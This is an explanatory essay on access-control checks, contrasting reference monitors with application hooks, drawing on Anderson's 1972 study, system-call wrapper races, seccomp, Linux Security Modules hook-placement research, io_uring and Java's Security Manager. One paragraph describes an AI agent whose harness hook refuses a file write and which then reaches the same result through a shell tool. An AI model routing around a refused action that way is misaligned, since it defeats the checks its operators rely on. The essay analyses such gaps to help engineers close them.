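# Reference monitors and managed execution paths: when a policy check in an application hook can be bypassed

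## What a reference monitor requires and what a managed path provides

A reference monitor is a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use a protected resource, such as a file, a device or another program, and blocks the attempts that the system's rules forbid. Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), written for the United States Air Force, gave the idea its standard form. It requires that the check run every time, that the programs under it be unable to alter it, and that it be small enough to analyse and test completely.

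Many applications rely on hooks, which are weaker than a reference monitor. A hook is a place where a program calls separate code before or after an operation so that this code can inspect or refuse it. The hook runs only when the application's own code reaches it. A managed path is a route that the application sends through this check. The same program may have other routes to the same result, and the hook does not run on those.

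An effect is a change or disclosure outside a program's own memory, such as a file write, a network message or a payment. An execution path is a route from a program's instructions to an effect. Whether a check protects anything depends on how many of the execution paths to an effect run through it.

### Who asks, who decides and who enforces

A policy check determines whether a party may perform an operation on a resource. The usual vocabulary comes from the *Guide to ABAC Definition and Considerations*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where ABAC stands for attribute-based access control. The subject is the person, device or service that requests an operation, and the object is the resource that needs protection. The policy is the set of rules used to determine whether to allow the request. A policy decision point applies the rules to produce a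 decision, and a policy enforcement point carries it out.

*Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026), a standard written for an OpenID working group, fixes the format of messages between the enforcement point and the decision point. Suppose Alice tries to open an account record. The enforcement point in the application sends a message that names the subject (Alice), the action (read) and the resource (account 123), and it may add context such as the time of day. The decision point compares this with its policy and returns "true" or "false". If the answer is "false", the enforcement point must block the request. The standard lets implementers choose the policy language and the internal design of the decision point.

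It also has to handle failures. A check is fail-closed if it refuses an action when no decision is available, and fail-open if it lets the action proceed. When an enforcement point sends several questions in one message and one of them causes an error, the answer to that question defaults to "false", which is fail-closed. An error that affects the whole message returns an HTTP error code with no decision, so whether the action proceeds depends on the enforcement point's code.

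The decision point and the enforcement point can sit in one program or on different machines. NIST's catalogue of security controls, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, notes that having one entity do both jobs is common but not always the best choice. Separating them lets an organisation keep its policy in one place, but the decision point can still rule only on the requests it receives. If a program writes a file without sending a request, the policy has no effect on that write. A component labelled an "enforcement point" also may not enforce anything. Gazitt and colleagues use the term, for consistency, for any client of their interface, including software that only queries which documents a user could open.

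### The shared Air Force computer of 1972

In the early 1970s, the Air Force wanted users with different security clearances, some with none, to share the same computer at the same time. Many of these users would write and run their own programs. The usual workaround was to clear everyone to the level of the most secret item on the machine, or to buy separate machines. Anderson estimated that a secure shared system could save 20 to 40 percent of the cost of operating computers that handled classified data. The supporting volume, Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972), says that two commands reported that less than one percent of the data in their planned systems was classified, yet they had to attempt security controls across the whole system.

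The obstacle was what the panel called the malicious user. Guards, locked rooms and encrypted lines keep outsiders away from a computer, but the malicious user already has a valid account and the right to run programs, and can use the computer itself to get at other people's data. The designers of existing systems had assumed a benign environment, and Anderson wrote that their controls were there to "contain accidents or errors".

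The panel's answer was the reference monitor, an idea it drew from earlier work by Lampson and by Graham and Denning. Each time a running program refers to data, to a device or to another program, the monitor compares the reference with a list of what the user behind that program may do. One can picture the list as a table with a row for each subject, a column for each object, and entries such as "read" or "write" in the cells. The hardware and software that implement the idea must meet three requirements:

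1. They must be tamper proof. If a program can change the check, the check's results are worthless.
2. They must run on every reference. If the check is off for some group of programs, then those programs have become part of the security apparatus and must meet the other two requirements themselves.
3. They must be small enough for analysis and tests whose completeness someone can assure. Without that, nobody can know that the check works correctly and always runs.

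The reasoning behind the second requirement permits exemptions, but each exempt program joins the trusted computing base, which is all the hardware and software whose failure would break the security policy. A long list of exemptions therefore violates the third requirement as well.

Anderson applied the requirements to a real machine, the HIS 635 with its operating system GCOS III. The hardware had a crude reference monitor, a register that confined each user's program to its own area of memory. To read or write a device, however, the program had to call the operating system's supervisor, and most of the supervisor ran with the memory check switched off, so the check did not cover work done there for the user. The supervisor could not meet the requirements as the checking mechanism itself, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to analyze completely. It was also open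 to tampering, as a number of successful penetration exercises had shown. Anderson thought a similar criticism applied to every other commercial system of the day.

The panel's best-known judgement was that providing security as an add-on to an existing system "will not suffice". It reasoned that a defence against a malicious user has to control what the operating system does on that user's behalf, and a layer on top of the operating system cannot do that. The Air Force's Global Weather Center and Logistics Command had already built such layers, in the form of large software packages that stood between application programs and the operating system. The account of them in Anderson's second volume is a fair early description of a managed path. It says the packages gave a degree of security where no programmer was hostile, seemed to offer little protection against a programmer who was, and used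 a great deal of storage and running time.

The panel did allow for one exception. It thought a secure query system could run on an existing Honeywell machine if the check covered all references to the database and users had only the query facilities, with no way to program. Some risk remained, chiefly that one of the builders might plant a hidden entry point. Given this exception, the panel's verdict on add-ons applies most strongly to machines where the people or programs under the check can run code of their own choosing.

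### Complete mediation and the current standard

Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, gave the second requirement the name most engineers know it by, complete mediation, which means that "every access to every object must be checked for authority." The rule covers start-up, crash recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation, and it requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. It also casts doubt on the common shortcut of reusing the result of an earlier check to save time, because the user may have lost the authority since then.

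Their paper also compares protecting an object to building an impenetrable wall around it, making a door in the wall, and posting a guard at the door. An application hook corresponds to the guard, and installing it does not build the wall, which may or may not already exist.

Saltzer and Schroeder listed complete mediation among eight design principles. They said the principles serve best as warnings, so a violation is a sign of possible trouble and a reason for careful review. The present American standard, control AC-25 in the NIST catalogue, instead requires an organisation to implement a reference monitor that is "tamperproof, always invoked, and small enough" for analysts to examine and test completely, which is nearly Anderson's wording. According to the accompanying discussion, protection against tampering keeps determined adversaries from compromising the mechanism, constant invocation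 keeps them from bypassing it, and small size helps analysts find latent flaws. The organisation specifies which access policies the monitor must enforce.

AC-25 is still in force in this form, and was not on the list of changes when NIST updated the catalogue in August 2025. But few organisations have to meet it. NIST groups its controls into low, moderate and high baselines, which are starting points for systems of increasing importance, and AC-25 is in none of them, according to CSF Tools' *AC-25*, a reference page for the control. A system can therefore meet even the high baseline without a reference monitor, so certified compliance with that baseline is not evidence that the system has one.

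### All paths, or at least one

The difference between the two kinds of check can be defined precisely with two sets of execution paths. For a given program and a protected effect, such as a change to one particular file, let P be the set of all execution paths by which the program can produce that effect. Let M be the subset of P on which a valid check runs. A check is valid if it examines the same action that follows and that action goes ahead only if the decision permits it.

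A reference monitor requires M = P. A managed path guarantees only that M is not empty.

The first statement is about every path and the second about at least one, so they need different evidence. A single demonstration in which the hook refuses a forbidden write shows that M is not empty. Showing that M equals P requires knowing every path in P, including routes that nobody planned, so no number of such demonstrations is enough. Saltzer and Schroeder observed that errors that open unwanted access paths go unnoticed in normal use, because normal use seldom includes attempts to take those paths. They concluded that reviewers have to inspect the software line by line, which is feasible only if the design is small and simple.

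Anderson's requirement that the monitor run on every reference amounts to requiring that M = P. His other two requirements are that the monitor resist tampering, which keeps M = P true while the program runs, and that it be small, which lets someone verify that M = P.

A system can reach M = P either by putting checks on more paths or by removing paths until only the checked ones remain. The panel had the second approach in mind for its query system, where taking away users' ability to program shrinks P a great deal. In practice, removing paths often takes less work, but users lose whatever the removed paths let them do.

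A reference monitor does not ensure that its policy is right, and it will apply a bad rule everywhere. Anderson also left several things outside the concept, including user identification, physical security and the protection of communication lines. If an intruder is misidentified as Alice, even a perfect monitor will grant the intruder all of Alice's access.

### A hook on one of two functions

Suppose a program has two functions. `write_file` writes text to a named file, and `run_shell` passes a command to the shell, the program that interprets typed commands. The developer puts a hook on `write_file` that allows writes only inside the project folder. The hook is meant to protect a settings file outside that folder.

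| What the program calls | Does the hook run? | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| `write_file`, with a target in the project folder | Yes | The write goes ahead |
| `write_file`, with the settings file as target | Yes | The hook refuses the write |
| `run_shell`, with a command that writes to the project folder | No | The write goes ahead unchecked |
| `run_shell`, with a command that writes to the settings file | No | The settings file changes |
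| `run_shell`, with a command that starts a script, which writes to the settings file | No | The settings file changes |

For the settings file, P contains the route through `write_file` and the routes through `run_shell`, while M contains only the `write_file` route. The hook works correctly on every call it receives, but its log would contain one refused attempt to change the settings file and no successful one, even though the file has changed.

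Adding a second hook on `run_shell` would only partly fix this, because the hook receives the text of a command and the rule is about files. If a command starts a script, the text includes the script's name, but which files change depends on the script's contents and any other programs it starts. The hook could refuse every command whose effects it cannot determine in advance, but enforcing that strictly would make `run_shell` almost unusable.

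The second repair is to remove the unchecked function. P then shrinks, and M equals P provided the program has no other route, such as a third-party library that opens files by itself. The third repair is to move the check to a point that the routes share. Both functions end in a request to the operating system to open or change a file, and a check there can examine the actual file, whichever function the request came from.

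A missing check is only one of the ways in which a check can fail to bind. There are four:

- *Uncovered path*: the program reaches the effect by a route on which nobody has placed a check, as with `run_shell`.
- *Check-use mismatch*: the check approves one object or argument and the operation then uses another, for instance because a file name points somewhere else by the time of the write.
- *Check skipped or failing open*: a check stands on the route, but some condition in the code leads around it, or the action proceeds when no decision arrives.
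- *Shared privilege*: the program runs with the same powers as its check and can therefore alter or remove it.

Shared privilege is the hardest of these to see in a system diagram because M may equal P when the program starts but not a moment later. Suppose `run_shell` has been removed, and the hook reads its rule from a file inside the project folder. The hook approves writes inside that folder, so the program can overwrite the rule, and the hook will then apply whatever the program wrote.

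### Mistakes and adversaries

The hook on `write_file` may still be worth having, because it can catch mistakes. Suppose the program makes 1,000 writes, 950 of them through `write_file`, and 20 of the 1,000 go outside the folder by mistake. If mistakes are spread evenly over the two functions, the hook stops about 19 of them. Mistakes happen on paths chosen for reasons unrelated to the check, so the share of actions that cross the hook roughly indicates the share of mistakes it will catch. The estimate is rough because errors may cluster in the shell if people use it for awkward jobs. Now suppose that whoever controls the program intends to change the settings file and knows about `run_shell`. The program, the hook, P and M are all unchanged, but the hook stops nothing, because that person can deliberately choose a path outside M and needs only one.

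The 1972 panel had noticed the same asymmetry. Anderson reported that accidental disclosure was rarer on shared computers than in the manual handling of secret papers, though he cautioned that this rested on informal statements by security staff. Such accidents were also seldom disastrous, because the person who saw the wrong data was usually harmless. The prospect of a deliberate attack was what kept the machines from shared use. Saltzer and Schroeder built the distinction into their definitions. They allowed that careful design can make an accidental bypass as unlikely as one wishes, but wrote that safeguards against mistakes "have little value in providing protection" if a user can deliberately bypass them.

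Some programs fit neither description well, and AI agents are the current example. An agent consists of a language model and a harness, the software that runs the model in a loop and carries out its tool calls. A tool call is the model's structured request that the harness run a named function with given arguments. A harness with `write_file` and `run_shell` as tools has the same structure as the program above, and a hook in it runs when the harness is about to carry out a call. If the hook refuses a write, the harness typically returns the refusal to the model as text, and the model may call `run_shell` next. This can happen without any intent to defeat the check, because the task is unfinished and another function is available. The estimate of 19 in 20 depends on the program's choice of path being unrelated to the check, so it no longer holds once refusals influence which path is chosen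 next.

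## Linux access checks: from system-call wrappers to hooks inside the kernel

An operating system's kernel controls files, devices and network connections on behalf of other programs. Those programs reach these resources through system calls, which are requests to the kernel such as "open this file". In the earlier example, `write_file` and `run_shell` both ended in a system call, so a check on system calls would seem to cover both. Many security tools of the late 1990s and early 2000s put their checks there. Engineers call these tools system-call wrappers because they run extra code before and after a call without changing the kernel code that performs it.

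Janus was a sandbox that limited which files and network connections an untrusted program could use. Garfinkel's *Traps and Pitfalls* (2003) describes the mistakes its developers made over several rewrites. Janus consisted of a small kernel module and a monitor, which was an ordinary process that held the policy. When the untrusted program tried to open a file, the module put the program to sleep and woke the monitor. The monitor read the file name, compared it with the policy and returned "allow" or "deny". If it returned "allow", the kernel continued with the call. The monitor was the policy decision point, and the module was the enforcement point.

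### Arguments that change after the check

This design is weak because of how programs pass arguments to the kernel. A program passes simple numbers in the processor's registers, and the kernel copies them at once. A file name or network address doesn't fit in a register, so the program keeps it in its own memory and passes the kernel a pointer to its location. The kernel fetches the name or address only when it needs it, after the wrapper has already fetched its own copy to check.

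The wrapper and the kernel therefore read the same memory separately, and the program can change it between the two reads. The thread that made the system call cannot do this, because it is paused while the monitor checks the call, but another thread of the program or another process that shares the memory can. The kernel may then open a different file from the one the wrapper approved. This is a form of the check-use mismatch from the previous section, known as a time-of-check-to-time-of-use race.

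To keep arguments from changing, Janus's module copied them into kernel memory, where the monitor and the kernel both used the copy. The copying took up about a quarter of the module's code, which was under 2,000 lines in all. However, a copied file name could still come to refer to a different file. Any part of its path through the directories may be a symbolic link, a small file that redirects to another name. If someone changes the link after the check, the same name leads to a different file.

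Garfinkel considered three rules that might have closed this gap by forbidding certain calls, but each one failed. A ban on creating links to forbidden files did not cover links that already existed. A ban on creating or renaming any link did not prevent the renaming of whole directories. A ban on opening links protected only the last part of a path, and the link could be in the middle. Programs with several threads caused further races because threads can share a current directory and a list of open files. Janus did not support such programs at the time.

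Some of the other mistakes were unrelated to timing. Janus kept its own record of the network protocol for each of a program's connections, but the developers overlooked a system call that makes one connection's number refer to another connection. After such a call the record was wrong, and Janus could approve a connection that its policy forbade. Experienced Unix programmers wrote that code, and several other people read it over several years without noticing the error. The fix was to get the protocol from the kernel each time.

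The checks also did not cover some paths. A program that is not allowed to open any file can still create one by crashing, because the kernel writes a core dump, a file containing an image of the program's memory. It can also receive an already open file from another process, or get a more privileged helper process to fetch data for it.

### Three wrapper systems under attack

Researchers knew of these races but had discussed them only briefly. Watson's 2007 paper *Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers* tested whether an attacker could win them reliably on real systems.

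| System | What Watson examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Generic Software Wrappers Toolkit (GSWTK) | 23 wrappers supplied with the toolkit, some by experiment and the rest by reading their code | 16 had at least one such flaw |
| Systrace | Two policies: a prerelease mode of Sudo that logs the commands of privileged users, and Sysjail, which confines processes | Sudo logged false commands, and a confined process could use a forbidden network address |
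| CerbNG | Rules supplied with the system | The rules could be bypassed, and the log could record false commands |

The attacks succeeded every time on all three systems. On the 3.2 GHz test machine, the gap between the wrapper's read and the kernel's was often 5,000 to 15,000 processor cycles for GSWTK, or about two to five millionths of a second. For Sudo it was more than 430,000 cycles, because Systrace passes each decision to a separate process. The longer gap made no measurable difference to the effort an attack took. A machine with several processors can run the attacking thread while the kernel runs. On a machine with one processor, the attacking thread can run when the kernel pauses during a call to wait for the disk or the network, as it sometimes does.

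Watson listed three GSWTK wrappers that did not have this flaw. Two checked only the system call number, and the third relied on the kernel's record of the process's privileges. The program cannot change either of these between the check and the use.

For rules about file names, the other wrappers could not guarantee that the action they checked was the action that followed. A path belongs to M, the validly checked part of P, only if the two are the same, so running on every system call was not enough. The flaws were easy to miss because wrappers seem to meet all three of Anderson's requirements for a reference monitor: they run with the kernel's protection, they are on the path of every system call, and they are small because they do not change the kernel's code.

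Developers had tried several defences. While a call was in progress, CerbNG blocked writes to the memory that held its arguments. Watson found errors in CerbNG's implementation and noted that the method can break legitimate programs that keep other data in the same block of memory. Systrace moved arguments to a reserved area of the program's memory, but all the program's threads share that area. Neither defence addressed changes in what a name refers to. Watson concluded that the checks belonged inside the kernel, where they can run while the kernel holds a lock on the object being checked, so that nothing else can change it.

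Even running a wrapper on every system call is hard if the wrapper runs in the program's own process. *Clair Obscur* (Gómez Moreno, Moutafis and colleagues, 2025) found that two recent tools of this kind, zpoline and lazypoline, miss some calls, including those a program makes before the wrapper loads.

### What seccomp can check

Linux has a built-in system-call filter named seccomp. A process gives the kernel a short filter program, and the kernel runs it on each later system call that process makes. The filter can let the call through, make it return an error, or end the process.

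Seccomp avoids the race by restricting what a filter can read. A filter receives the system-call number and the register values but cannot follow pointers, so it never reads memory that the program could change afterwards. This also means it cannot determine which file a program is trying to open. A filter can block all file opens, but it cannot enforce the rule from the earlier example, that writes must stay inside one folder.

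The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* states that "System call filtering isn't a sandbox". It presents filtering as a way to reduce the amount of kernel code that a program can reach, and advises developers to combine it with other protections. According to the documentation, the biggest pitfall is checking a system call's number without checking the convention used to make the call. Some processors support more than one convention, and the same number can mean different calls under different conventions, so the filter may allow a call it was meant to block.

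Since version 5.0, Linux has also let a filter pass a call to another process, the supervisor, which can read the file name from the program's memory. This design is close to that of Janus and has the same race. If the supervisor replies that the call may continue, the kernel reads the arguments from the program's memory again, and an attacker may have rewritten them in the meantime. The Linux man-pages entry *seccomp_unotify(2)* therefore warns that the mechanism "can not be used to implement a security policy!"

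The supervisor can avoid the race by copying the argument into its own memory, checking the copy, performing the operation with it and returning the result. The program's own call never runs. This suits the intended use, where a supervisor performs an operation that the program lacks the privilege to do, such as attaching a disk for a container. According to the Linux man-pages, a supervisor should let the original call continue only if the kernel or another mechanism would still block an unsafe call when the arguments change after the check.

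The arrangement fails closed, so if no supervisor is listening, the call returns an error and does not run. But it can still have a form of shared privilege, because a program that can still install filters can add one whose result takes precedence over the supervisor's.

### Hooks next to the operation

By the time of Watson's tests, Linux already had a framework for checks inside the kernel, called Linux Security Modules (LSM). LSM, part of the kernel since version 2.6 in 2003, is a set of hooks at many points in the kernel's source code. The hooks' policy comes entirely from a module the administrator chooses, such as SELinux or AppArmor, which supplies the functions that return "allow" or "deny".

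The system call that moves the reading position in an open file shows how a hook works. The program passes a descriptor, a number that identifies one of its open files. The kernel uses the descriptor to find its own record of the file and passes that record to the hook. If the hook allows the operation, the kernel updates the position in the same record. The check and the operation use the same lookup, and the record is in kernel memory, which the program cannot write to.

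Edwards, Jaeger and Zhang (2002), in *Runtime Verification of Authorization Hook Placement for the Linux Security Modules Framework*, explained that a check is easy to place at the system-call boundary because every request from a program has to cross it. There is no such boundary inside the kernel. Any kernel function may touch sensitive data, so the LSM developers had to decide by hand which functions needed a hook. Moving the checks into the kernel in effect replaced doubts about whether each check was valid with doubts about whether every path had one.

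Edwards and colleagues looked for gaps by modifying Linux 2.4.16 to log system calls, hooks and operations on sensitive data as it ran. They assumed that most hooks were in the right place, so they treated inconsistent checks as suspicious. For example, they flagged an operation if it was checked on one route through the code but not on another, even though the system call and inputs were the same. They found three errors in the file system's hooks, which the developers then fixed. The method was fairly simple, but it covered only the code that the test programs ran.

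### Verification in seven steps

The same three researchers also tried to examine the paths that no test had run. *Using CQUAL for Static Analysis of Authorization Hook Placement* (Zhang, Edwards and Jaeger, 2002) analysed the kernel's source code without executing it.

They first had to define what counts as protected. They chose twelve kinds of kernel data, including files, running tasks, network sockets and shared memory, and called any read or write of a field in such data a controlled operation. Complete mediation then means that a hook checks an object before any controlled operation uses it. They broke the problem into seven steps for each variable that refers to such an object:

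1. Find the function in which the variable first gets its object.
2. Find the controlled operations on the object and the functions that contain them.
3. Find the function in which a hook checks the object.
4. Confirm that any controlled operations in that function come after the hook.
5. Confirm that the variable does not get a different object after the hook. If it does, start again from that point.
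6. Trace every chain of function calls from the function in step 1 to the functions in step 2.
7. Confirm that each of those chains includes a hook.

Steps 6 and 7 look for uncovered paths, and step 5 looks for one kind of check-use mismatch. The hard part is tracing every chain of calls through a program as large as a kernel. The researchers traced these chains with types, the labels a compiler uses to reject the wrong kind of value, as when a program tries to divide a number by a word. CQUAL, an existing analysis tool for C, lets programmers add their own labels.

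The analysis uses two labels, `checked` and `unchecked`. Every protected object starts as `unchecked` and becomes `checked` only by passing a hook. Functions that perform controlled operations on an object require it to be `checked`. CQUAL follows the labels from function to function and reports a type error if an `unchecked` object can reach a function that requires a `checked` one.

The kernel was too large to label by hand, so the researchers modified a compiler to find where the labels belonged and wrote scripts to insert them. CQUAL gave each variable a single label for its whole life, so it could not show that an object had passed a hook halfway through a function. To work around this, the scripts created a new `checked` variable after each hook and replaced the old one with it in the lines that followed.

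Even a run without errors would not have proved that M = P. The analysis skipped global variables, which made up less than 2 percent of the protected objects. It could miss an error when code got an object from a field of a larger structure, because CQUAL treated the object as having whatever label the context required. The analysis also depended on the assumption that kernel code reaches sensitive data only through the twelve chosen kinds.

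An object may also pass a hook other than the one the operation requires. Deleting a file, for example, requires separate permissions to search its directory, write to that directory and remove an entry from it. Zhang and colleagues showed that a separate label for each check could represent these requirements. The list of checks each operation needs would come from the logs of the runtime study.

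### 524 type errors

The analysis covered four parts of Linux 2.4.9, with the LSM hooks as they stood in September 2001. It reported 524 path type errors, each a distinct chain of calls that passes an unchecked object to a function that requires a checked one.

| Part of the kernel | Path type errors | After removal of "safe" functions |
|---|---|---|
| File system | 73 | 37 |
| Memory management | 18 | 14 |
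| Networking | 431 | 73 |
| Communication between processes | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 524 | 126 |

Most of these errors were false alarms. Many came from functions that change a protected object only for housekeeping. One such function lowers the count of kernel components using a file's record and releases the record when the count reaches zero. The analysis treated this function as sensitive because it writes to a field, although no user gains anything from it. Zhang and colleagues reviewed the functions at the ends of the error paths, identified those they judged "safe" and reran the analysis. The number of errors fell by about three quarters.

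They called this manual work painful, though they expected most of it to carry over to later kernel versions. The result also depends on human judgement, because each "safe" function is an exemption that someone has to recheck whenever the function changes.

The researchers were surprised to find only "a couple of" errors that an attacker could exploit, which suggests that the developers had done fairly well at placing the hooks by hand.

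### A file lock, mapped files and the kernel's own writes

The clearest flaw was in file locking, which lets a program reserve a file so that others do not change it at the same time. When a program requested a lock by passing a file descriptor, the kernel looked up the file and ran the hook on it. The kernel then passed the descriptor, instead of the checked file, to the function that sets the lock, and that function looked up the file again. Between the two lookups, another thread could make the descriptor refer to a different file, and the kernel would then lock a file that no hook had checked.

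This is the same race that defeated the wrappers, now inside the kernel. Putting the check next to the operation did not prevent it, because the code between them discarded the checked object and looked it up again. Login programs try to lock a file that every user may read, so an unauthorised lock on it could interfere with logins. Linux without LSM did not have the flaw, because its own validation came after the second lookup. Zhang and colleagues posted a patch to the LSM mailing list in January 2002, and later kernels included the fix.

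Ordinary testing would probably have missed this flaw, because a well-behaved program has no reason to swap a descriptor during a call. The static analysis found it at once because the object in the second lookup had never passed a hook and was therefore `unchecked`.

Another finding concerned memory-mapped files. A program can ask the kernel to make a file appear as part of its own memory. The program then reads the file by reading memory, and the kernel loads each part of the file when the program first touches it. LSM had a hook on every ordinary file read, but none on these loads. If an administrator tightened the file's permissions after the program had mapped it, the program could keep reading it. Saltzer and Schroeder had warned in 1975 about relying on an earlier check in this way.

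The LSM developers did not add a hook for this path. They explained that checking every read was optional, and that modules would use this check only for files that programs had not mapped. They then documented this for the read and write hooks, so module developers could learn that a check on each read would not apply to mapped files.

The last group involved operations that the kernel starts itself. When a program crashes, the kernel checks permission to create the core dump file but not the writes that follow, although a hook would check each write by an ordinary program. A background task that frees memory also saves file records to disk without a check. Zhang and colleagues had not fully examined such paths and reported no fix, but they thought the operations were clearly sensitive because the kernel's developers had put some limits of their own on them.

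Anderson's rule about exemptions could justify the missing checks, since the kernel is already part of the trusted computing base and checking its own actions adds little if the code is correct. This argument fits core dumps less well than the background task, because the program decides what is in its memory when it crashes, and Garfinkel had counted core dumps among the ways a sandboxed program could create a file without opening one.

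### PeX and the missing specification

By 2018 the kernel had nearly 16 million lines of code and 190 LSM hooks. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2019), a team led by a different Zhang, built PeX, a tool that could analyse the whole kernel. It searches for missing, inconsistent and redundant checks of three kinds: LSM hooks, traditional file permissions, and capabilities, which divide the administrator's powers into separate parts.

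A kernel is hard to analyse at this scale partly because many of its function calls are indirect, meaning that the line of code making the call does not name its target. For instance, each file system supplies its own function for writing, and the kernel calls the right one through a pointer in a table. Linux 4.18.5 had about 115,000 indirect calls. A simple method that accepts any function of the matching type gave about 81,000 possible targets for each. PeX used the structure of the tables to resolve 92 percent of the calls, with an average of about six targets each.

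PeX also needs no list of sensitive operations. It starts from known checks and finds the functions they protect. It then searches for other paths from a system call to the same functions, and warns if the check is missing there. One such function reads a symbolic link. The system call for reading links passed through an LSM hook before reaching this function, but a special command of the XFS file system reached it without passing that hook. Even if a module forbade a program to read a link, the program could still read it through XFS.

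The kernel's developers accepted that report after some argument. Some of them thought it was enough that the XFS command required an administrator capability, while others thought the LSM hook was necessary as well. Zhang, Shen and colleagues agreed that the hook was necessary, because LSM is meant to limit the damage from a compromised program even if it has the administrator's powers.

PeX produced more than 2,000 groups of warnings. The team reviewed them by hand and reported 36 errors, of which the developers confirmed 14. Two of the 14 were redundant checks, which waste time but leave no gap. The team listed the other 22 reports as ignored in a table, and wrote that the developers declined to fix nine because they thought nobody could exploit them. A later version of the work, *Automatic Permission Check Analysis for Linux Kernel* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), reported 45 errors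 in the same kernel, with 17 confirmed.

Some of the unconfirmed reports may be real errors. Eight of the 22 concern network connections that the kernel opens for its own use, some of them for file systems shared between machines. These connections lack the hooks that check a program's connections. They resemble the kernel-initiated operations that the 2002 study left unresolved. Whether they are errors depends on whether LSM is supposed to control the kernel's own actions.

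In another case, PeX reported that the code for loading programs lacked a hook whose name suggests that it covers every file the kernel reads. The developers replied that the hook was only for firmware and kernel modules. Zhang, Shen and colleagues found no documentation of that limit, and they found another part of the kernel that used the hook for other files. PeX therefore had no documented or consistently followed rule to check the code against.

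PeX also misses a sensitive function if no path to it has a check, because it assumes that existing checks show which functions need protection. The runtime study of 2002 relied on a similar assumption.

In 2012 Muthukumaran, Jaeger and Ganapathy tried a method of placing hooks that does not need existing ones. They applied it to two large server programs, the X server, which manages the screen on many Unix systems, and the PostgreSQL database. They proposed that a server should authorise every choice a client makes, both of an object from a shared collection and of what to do with it. An analysis of the source code can find where clients make those choices and suggest hooks there. They judged the suggested hooks to be as effective as those that programmers had placed by hand over several years. The PeX team, however, thought that earlier analyses of these two programs could not handle a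 program as large as the Linux kernel.

### io_uring, a path that arrived before its hooks

New features add new paths to a kernel. Linux 5.1, for example, added io_uring in 2019 as a faster way to perform input and output. A program writes its requests into a queue in memory that it shares with the kernel, and the kernel carries them out and puts the results in a second queue. One system call can submit many requests. In one mode, a kernel thread polls the queue, so the program can submit requests without making any system call.

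Tools that watch system calls therefore miss the individual operations requested through the queue. A seccomp filter checks the calls that create and operate the queue but not the requests inside it, so a rule that forbids an operation's system call does not block the same operation in the queue. A filter's author can close this gap by forbidding the creation of queues, but programs then lose the speed that queues provide.

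LSM was in a better position because a queued request to open a file reaches the same kernel code and hook as an ordinary request. However, io_uring also added operations with no older equivalent. A program could submit requests under an identity it had registered earlier, and it could ask for a kernel thread to watch the queue. LSM had no hooks for either until Linux 5.16, in January 2022, more than two and a half years after io_uring appeared. That summer, Linux 5.19 let programs send device-specific commands through the queue, again without a hook, which was added shortly afterwards.

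In 2025, Linux 6.15 added a hook that lets a security module block a program from using io_uring entirely. Administrators can now block programs that do not need io_uring from using it, which is easier than judging each kind of request. The error counts above do not measure LSM's current coverage, since the newest describe a kernel from 2018. Developers still place the hooks by hand, so someone has to notice when a new kind of operation needs one.

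## Checks inside a language runtime: Java, Python and rewritten programs

LSM's hooks run in the kernel, and a program cannot write to the kernel's memory. But many other checks run in the same process as the code they restrict. These checks are often part of a language runtime, the software that executes programs written in a language such as Java or Python and supplies their standard libraries.

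A check in the runtime can use information that the kernel lacks. The kernel can detect that a process is opening a file, while the runtime can also identify which library made the call and which part of the application called that library. The check also adds little overhead, because reaching it takes only a function call.

Its weakness is shared privilege. The operating system grants permissions to the process as a whole, so the check and the code under it can write to the same memory and make the same system calls. This gives hostile code several ways around the check:

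- It can overwrite the check's rules or instructions.
- It can jump to an instruction just past the check.
- It can make a system call itself, without going through the function that contains the check.

Usually the language has to prevent these. Java, for example, does not let a program write to an arbitrary memory address or jump to an arbitrary instruction. But Java and Python programs can load native code, which is machine code that the processor runs directly, often compiled from C. The language's rules do not apply to native code, so one native library can do everything on the list.

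### Java's Security Manager

Java included the Security Manager from its first version, originally to confine applets, small programs that a web browser downloaded and ran. According to OpenJDK's *JEP 411* (2021), a proposal from the project that develops Java, the core library in that version had only eight packages, so it was feasible to have their sensitive functions call the Security Manager before acting.

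A function that opened a file for writing first looked up the current Security Manager. If there was none, the function opened the file. Otherwise it passed the file name to the manager, which either returned normally or raised an error that ended the call before the file opened. The manager was the policy decision point, and each library function was an enforcement point.

At first, Java's security manager approved every request from local code and kept applets away from files and the network. Java 1.2 instead gave each body of code its own permissions, so one library could read a particular folder and another could open network connections. The manager then had to determine whose permissions applied to a call, because an application often reaches a file through a library that calls another library.

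Java used stack inspection to decide whether to allow an operation. The runtime keeps a call stack, a list of the functions that have started but not finished. When a library function requested permission, the security manager checked the stack from the newest call to the oldest and refused if any function came from code without that permission. Untrusted code could not delete a file by calling a trusted library function, because the untrusted code was still on the stack.

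Sometimes a library has to act on its own authority. For example, the function that returns the local time reads Java's time-zone file, and an application with no right to read files should still be able to get the time. The time library therefore marked this step as privileged, so the inspection stopped at the library and ignored its callers. Mullan and Buckley (2024), in *JEP 486*, counted more than 1,200 methods that had to raise their privileges in this way, and more than 1,000 that had to check for permission. Developers had to get each privileged step and permission check right by hand, as with the hooks in the Linux kernel.

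Critics objected that stack inspection depended on incidental details of how Java ran programs. Wallach and Felten responded in *Understanding Java Stack Inspection* by modelling stack inspection in a formal logic of access control, where each decision corresponds to constructing a proof.

Another problem is that the stack lists only unfinished calls. Suppose an untrusted function returns a file name, and trusted code then opens that file. The untrusted function chose the file, but it has left the stack, so the manager ignores its permissions. *Beyond Stack Inspection*, by Pistoia, Banerjee and Naumann, cites earlier work that had found the security model flawed in this respect. Saltzer and Schroeder had asked for a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, and stack inspection falls somewhat short of that.

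### Why Java's maintainers gave it up

OpenJDK deprecated the Security Manager in Java 17, in 2021, mainly because it took a lot of work to maintain and few people used it. Browsers no longer ran applets, and permissions were hard to set up for other programs. A developer who only wanted to limit which folder an application could read still had to work out and grant every other permission the application needed. Stack inspection added to the work, because a library usually couldn't use a permission unless the application calling it had the same one.

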